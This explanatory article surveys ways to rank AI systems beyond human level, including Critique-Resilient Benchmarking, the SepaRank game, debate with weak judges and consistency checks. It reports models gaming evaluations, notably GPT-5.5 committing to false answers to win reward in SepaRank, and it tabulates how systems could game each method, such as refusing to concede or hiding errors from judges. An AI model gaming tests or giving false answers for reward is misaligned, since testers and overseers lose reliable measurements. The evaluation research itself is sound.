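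Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. A test could instead require the system to supply the questions itself, with answers that people can verify. The difficulty of the questions would then no longer depend on what a human author can think of.

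A trial could run like this:

1. The testers draw a field by lot, so that the system can't prepare a favourite subject.
2. The system publishes a question and a hash that commits it to an answer.
3. Specialists and rival systems get a month to answer the question.
4. The system reveals its answer, and people check it by formal proof, calculation or experiment.

The system earns a point if its answer is right and nobody else found it. It could cheat by working backwards from a solution, for example by multiplying two enormous primes, publishing the product and asking for the factors. Nobody else would find them, but earning a point this way requires no intelligence.

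Before showing specialists the answer, the testers could ask them whether they would want the question answered for its own sake. This would exclude the product of two arbitrary primes, but a clever system could disguise the same trick as a natural question about curves or networks. This test would also reward systems that are good at making their questions sound important.

Experiments offer a better defence, because the system can't fix the result in advance. It could name an experiment that nobody has run and predict the outcome, such as how strongly each of 50 new molecules will bind to a certain protein. Specialists would make their own predictions, and a laboratory would run the experiment. The system would earn credit only for the margin by which it beat the specialists, so it would gain nothing from safe predictions that they would also get right.

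Even a perfect record would show only what the system can do on questions it chose itself. Some of the mathematicians who read OpenAI's October manuscripts suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific or ran against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model partly selected the 4,000 problems it was tested on, and it may have favoured questions it had a good chance of answering. Testers can limit this by drawing narrow topics and counting every topic on which the system fails to produce a valid question. They would still need enough specialists to check the answers, and a system that can write a new question every minute could occupy all the available specialists within an afternoon.

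## Ranking systems without an answer key

When systems produce answers faster than specialists can check them, testers can compare the systems with each other instead of judging whether each answer is right. In chess, for example, a program may choose moves that no grandmaster understands, but anyone who knows the rules can see which side won.

### How ratings measure play beyond any human

Chess federations rate players with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. It predicts player A's score against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

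E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two players' ratings. A player rated 400 points higher is a 10-to-1 favourite, with an expected score of 0.91. After the game, each player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. If the multiplier is 10, the favourite gains 0.9 points by winning and loses 9.1 by losing.

Elo's formula is a form of the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. In that model, the chance that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference between their strengths, and one unit of strength equals about 174 Elo points. This formula has the same shape as the one for the chance of answering a test item correctly, with an opponent in place of the item.

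Such a scale has no ceiling as long as the opponents keep improving too. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, by four games to one. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version 100–0. No person had to understand the games to record the result. But winning every game gives only a lower bound on the gap in strength. We can be 95% confident that AlphaGo Zero would win at least 97% of such games, which puts it at least 600 points ahead. Measuring the gap more precisely would require an opponent closer to its level.

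### Why most tasks have no referee

Most intellectual work has no outcome that settles who did better, as checkmate does in chess. If two systems each write a treatment plan or a legal brief, somebody has to judge which is better, and the ranking can't be more reliable than that judgement.

On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, members of the public compare two anonymous answers and vote for one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Voters can reward only the qualities they notice, so a subtly wrong answer may beat a correct one that is harder to follow. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) finds that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI do not necessarily do better on LMArena. The two benchmarks may measure different things, but a popular model is not always the one that reasons best. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* also mentions concerns that developers enter models they have tuned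 for the kinds of questions visitors ask.

Testers can replace the voters with an AI judge, which is cheaper but has biases of its own. *QEDBench* (2026) compared AI judges with more than 1,000 hours of human grading on university-level proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated the average grade by 0.18 and Llama 4 Maverick by 0.36, on a scale where people gave the best system 0.91. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang (2026) recommends that anyone who uses AI judges report tests for bias and estimate how far the judges' errors depend on each other. If the judges tend to make the same errors, using five of them is little better than using one.

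### Critique-Resilient Benchmarking

Marro and colleagues designed their method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, for a time when people can no longer write the questions or grade the answers. Judges decide narrow questions, such as whether a particular counterexample refutes a particular lemma, instead of grading a whole proof. This is often easy, even when it may be impossible to check that 50 pages contain no error.

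1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
2. Every other model looks for an error in that answer or a flaw in the question. If the judges uphold a single objection, the question is out.
3. The other models answer each question that survives.
4. The question's author accepts each answer or objects to it. An objection has to point to something specific, such as a false step, a counterexample or a gap that prevents anyone from checking the argument.
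5. The author and the answerer debate the objection for up to five turns each, and either may concede.
6. A panel made up of the models not involved rules on that objection alone. If the panel is not unanimous, a person decides.

The answer counts as correct if no objection succeeds. If the judges are sound, an upheld objection shows that the answer is wrong, but an answer that survives every objection may still contain an error that nobody found. Testers can later run stronger critics on the same questions and revise the results.

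An answer also fails if the judges agree that it is too obscure to check, so the method measures both how well a system solves problems and how well it explains its answers. It could seriously underrate a superhuman system whose correct answers its rivals can't follow.

The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model in which each answerer plays against each question:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β − θ)))

P is the chance that the answer survives, β is the answerer's strength and θ is the question's difficulty. The difficulty is the author's usual level plus an adjustment for the particular question. If an author whose usual level is 1.5 writes a question that is 0.5 harder than usual, θ is 2. An answer to that question has a 73% chance of surviving if the answerer's strength is 3, and a 12% chance if it is 0. The 3-unit gap in strength corresponds to about 520 Elo points.

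A computer estimates the models' strengths from their wins and losses, but it can't fully separate the skills involved. An answer may survive because the question was easy or because the critic missed an error, and the record looks the same either way. Marro and colleagues therefore give each model one rating for answering and another for writing questions and finding errors combined. The two ratings correlate at 0.69, so a model that scores well on one usually scores well on the other.

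### What the ratings could separate

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from the old GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in all, and people spent about 90 hours settling disputes. GPT-3.5 wrote a valid question in only eight areas, even with five tries per area, while the four strongest models succeeded in all 44.

The valid questions produced 1,897 usable results, and the answer survived in 65% of them. Ratings fitted to some of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the results on the others. The answerer ratings had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three recent mathematics contests.

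Those correlations partly reflect the wide gap between the strong and weak models. On all three contests, four of the models scored above 80% and the other four below 30%. A method that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each at random would still get an average correlation of about 0.76. The experiment shows that the method can distinguish models as far apart as GPT-5.2 and GPT-3.5, which testers could already do.

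It shows much less about the strongest models. Marro and colleagues later had GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, mark the answers. It judged that each of the four leading models had answered 97% to 99% of the questions correctly, so the questions were close to saturated for these models from the start. Having models write the questions means the test no longer depends on human authors, but it doesn't ensure that the questions are hard enough. It might help to reward models for writing questions that stump strong rivals in particular.

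### Weak judges of strong systems

Marro and colleagues used each of the eight models in turn as the judge, to simulate people judging superhuman systems. The ranking of answerers stayed the same even when GPT-3.5 was the judge. With five of the other models as the judge, at most two neighbouring answerers in the ranking swapped places.

This is weak evidence, because the human judges had little influence on the ranking. The panel had settled most disputes unanimously, and people ruled on only 44 objections to answers, or 2.3% of the results. Deciding these by coin toss would have changed about 22 of the rulings. People also ruled on 17 objections to the questions or the authors' own answers. Each of these could affect several results, but the total is still small.

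A more informative measure is how often the weak models agreed with people on individual objections. Marro and colleagues report consistently high agreement, but the main run had only 61 objections to compare. The judges' instructions also made the task easier by telling them that a concession confirms the objection, so when an answerer admitted its mistake, a judge could rule correctly without understanding the mathematics. GPT-3.5 still ruled incorrectly in one printed case, where the answerer conceded that it had confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator. GPT-3.5 explained that the objection was valid but then voted for the answerer.

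Another check appears to show that finding errors is much easier than avoiding them, but it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 can recognise a sound answer. GPT-5.4 judged that GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, yet agreed with 95% of its critiques. The paper also reports each model's F1 score, which ignores cases where both models find nothing wrong. Comparing GPT-3.5's F1 score with the 95% shows that there were hardly any such cases, so a critic that objected to everything would have scored about as well.

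The test supports the modest claim that a judge who can't solve a problem can sometimes rule on one narrow objection to a solution. But the judges could use AI tools to understand the graduate-level questions, and none of them had to judge an argument that no available book or tool could help them understand, from a system that would make false claims to win.

A harder experiment gave much worse results. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and at least one was right. In a standard debate, each model defended its answer to the end, and a weaker model then chose between them. The judge was right 49.2% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

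Jiang and colleagues point out that most of the encouraging results on debate come from experiments in which the judge lacks information, such as the text a question is about. A debater can then help by quoting the relevant passage. A judge who has all the information but can't follow the reasoning is in a worse position, and people judging a superhuman system would be in that position.

In their alternative, the two models look for the specific point that causes their disagreement, and each can change its answer. The judge's accuracy rose to 62.1%. Much of the gain probably came because the two models often settled the matter themselves, which left the judge less to decide. Jiang and colleagues show that when the models usually reach agreement, the result depends mainly on them and only slightly on the judge.

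Concessions therefore help the judge in both experiments. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason in good faith, which is much harder to assume in a contest where a model's developer wants it to rank first. Marro and colleagues could test their method under more realistic conditions by training answerers never to concede, planting known errors in their answers, and measuring how often weak judges still uphold the correct objections.

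### SepaRank

Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, try to do without a judge altogether. In their game, SepaRank, a model does well by asking questions that divide the other models. One turn works like this:

1. A proposer writes a question with two possible answers, which we can call yes and no, and commits to one of them without showing it.
2. Five other models, the solvers, each state the probability that the committed answer is yes.
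3. The proposer earns four times the variance of those probabilities, which is a measure of how widely they are spread.
4. Each solver loses the square of the difference between its probability and the committed answer, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0.

Suppose three solvers say 90% and two say 10%. The proposer earns 0.61 out of a maximum of 0.96 for a panel of five. If the committed answer is yes, the first three solvers lose 0.01 each and the other two lose 0.81 each. A solver that always says 50% loses 0.25 per question, so confidence helps only when there is good reason for it. Every model takes both roles, and the final ranking weights the two roles equally.

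This scoring discourages questions that only the proposer can answer, such as one about the factors of a huge number that the proposer made by multiplying them. Sensible solvers all answer 50%, so the variance of their answers is zero and the proposer earns nothing.

The defence works only if solvers report low confidence when they are likely to be wrong. GPT-4o mini was often confident and wrong, and its average loss of 0.388 was worse than if it had answered 50% every time. An unanswerable question can still split a panel that includes several models like this. A proposer can also earn a good reward with questions that separate weak models from strong ones but don't help to rank the strong ones. To counter this, the game gradually increases how often it picks solvers that have done well.

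Han and colleagues tested 11 models from five companies, limiting them to very little or no reasoning to save money. The models played ten 20-round games in each of two formats. In one, the proposers wrote short Python programs that output 0 or 1, and in the other they asked questions in ordinary language. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both formats, and GPT-4o mini came last. The rank correlation between the two formats was 0.93, according to *measuring intelligence beyond human*, arxiviq's newsletter summary of the paper.

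The results also agree fairly well with conventional tests.

| Comparison | Rank correlation with SepaRank |
|---|---|
| Average of the conventional benchmarks | 0.94 |
| Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to | 0.95 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.90 |
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 0.70 |
| GSM-Symbolic, school arithmetic with changed names and numbers | 0.61 |

With only 11 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, given a measured correlation of 0.70. The models also range from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, and most reasonable tests would put those two in the right order. As with Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, agreement on such a mixed group is weak evidence that the method can separate the strongest models. In the ordinary-language games, it did not reliably separate GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.4.

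### When false answers pay

The game scores solvers against the answer the proposer committed to, whether or not that answer is true. In the program format, 87% of these answers matched what the program returned. The incorrect ones earned 2.4 times as much reward as the correct ones.

Committing to a false answer benefits the proposer because it changes what the solvers have to predict. Some solvers confidently give the correct answer, while others suspect a trick and hedge or say the opposite, so the panel splits. One proposer asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". In a version that showed solvers who wrote each question, a model reasoned that this proposer was unpredictable and answered 50% to be safe.

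This affected the ranking at the top. According to arxiviq, GPT-5.5 committed to false answers 41% of the time, more than any other model, and sometimes used the same program template once honestly and once dishonestly. Claude Opus 4.8 was honest in 97.5% of its commitments, and the explanatory comments it put in 92% of its programs made them easy to solve. It ranked third as a solver but fifth overall in the program games.

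Han and colleagues think it is reasonable to measure how well a model understands the other players. Poker players need that ability, but a ranking that rewards bluffing would mislead a tester who wants to compare scientific reasoning. When the questions are about programs, the tester can easily fix this by running each program and scoring solvers against its real output. For ordinary questions, the tester would need the answer key that the game was meant to replace.

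Even so, testers could make the ranking more useful by reporting results for the two roles separately. Writing helpful comments would then not lower a model's results as a solver, though those results would still depend partly on how well it guessed who was bluffing.

Models can also copy each other, since they all see the earlier rounds. arxiviq reports that the share of duplicate questions in the ordinary-language games rose from 3% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five. Some questions had no fixed answer, such as whether the reader's player name was on a list of five. The rules allow such questions because they don't require a question to have a true answer.

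### Catching contradictions

A third approach checks whether a system's answers are consistent with one another. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and testers can know this without knowing the correct answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this approach on the premise that people who can't tell whether a superhuman decision is right may still notice that two decisions break a simple logical rule.

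"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" reports contradictions in three areas. A strong chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse in some later years, although a record can only stay the same or improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record. The chess result is the most relevant to superintelligence, because the engine played better than any person, but people could still prove that some of its evaluations were wrong.

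A contradiction can also show how large an error must be. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that a bridge will open on time and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance that it won't. The two chances should add up to 100%, so at least one is off by 10 points or more. Someone could profit from the mistake by selling the system a bet on each outcome for 60 cents, with the winning bet paying $1. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whether or not the bridge opened on time.

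Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used this kind of guaranteed profit to measure consistency in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate once the outcomes were known. Consistency is therefore a useful early sign of quality for questions that won't have an answer for years.

Consistency is only an indirect sign of accuracy, because errors can be consistent. A system with a false but coherent theory of the economy could pass every check, while a better forecaster with a few contradictions would fail some. Consistency checks can prove that a system makes mistakes but not that it is good, so they are a poor basis for a ranking on their own.

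Marro and colleagues ran a related check across different models, looking for contradictions between two answers that had both survived criticism. When two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 14% to 18% when one of the answers came from GPT-3.5, but only 0.2% (3 of 1,570 pairs) when both came from the four strongest models. Either these models rarely made errors that escaped criticism, or they made the same ones, and the check can't show which. The second possibility is more worrying for a test of superintelligence, because the strongest models may have learned from much the same data.

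### What each method needs and misses

| Method | What it needs | What it misses | How a system could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | Strong rivals, and a subject in which someone can point to an error | Errors that no rival finds | Refusing to concede; hiding errors where judges can't follow; accepting answers from related models |
| SepaRank | Many models that report their confidence accurately | Whether the committed answer is true | Committing to false answers; copying questions that worked before |
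| Consistency checks | Questions with a known logical connection | Errors that fit together | Recognising connected questions and adjusting the answers to match |

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking is the most promising of the three for mathematics and programming, where a counterexample or a failed test can settle a dispute. It would be much harder to use for a business strategy, because a bad strategy may contain no single step that anyone can prove wrong. Testers should use a formal proof instead where one is available.

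SepaRank could apply to almost any subject, but its rankings depend the least on whether answers are true. Until honest answers score at least as well as false ones, a high rank is better evidence of skill at the game than of general ability.

Consistency checks take little effort to run and work well alongside either method. A tester can make them harder to game by asking the connected questions in separate sessions and wording them differently. A system might still put every question into a standard form before answering. That would remove many contradictions without making the answers more accurate, although it would also make the system more dependable for users.

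### Putting people on the scale

None of these methods shows how far a system is above people unless people take part. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, ratings measure only the differences between systems. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking sets the average strength of the tested models to zero, so a rating compares a model only with the other models tested.

Some lists rate the best chess engines above 3,500, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2,882. The difference between these numbers is not a reliable measure of the engines' advantage over people, because the engines on those lists got their ratings by playing each other. The advantage is certainly enormous, but its exact size in points depends on how well someone has aligned the two scales.

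Go allows a more direct comparison between people and machines, because Lee Sedol played AlphaGo. AlphaGo won four of the five games, which suggests a lead of about 240 Elo points, and AlphaGo Zero was at least 600 points further ahead. AlphaGo's lead over Lee is the more uncertain figure, because four wins in five are compatible with a true winning rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. More games between the two machines would therefore hardly improve the comparison with people.

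Testers could build the same kind of link into Critique-Resilient Benchmarking by having specialists answer some of the questions under the same rules. Suppose that on a group of questions, the specialists' answers survive half the time and a system's answers survive 95% of the time. The system's odds of success are then 19 times as high as the specialists', which puts it about 2.9 units, or 510 Elo points, ahead of them.

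If the specialists fail every question, or the system passes every one, the data give only a lower bound on the gap. Testers could then compare the specialists with an older model on easier questions, and the older model with the system on harder ones. Each comparison adds uncertainty, and the method assumes that a single measure of strength predicts success on both easier and harder questions.

Such a chain also depends on the older models remaining available. Marro and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3 Pro Preview out of a later check because it had been deprecated. Testers who expect to need a human comparison should therefore collect specialists' results while some current models are still close to the specialists' level, and arrange to keep access to those models.
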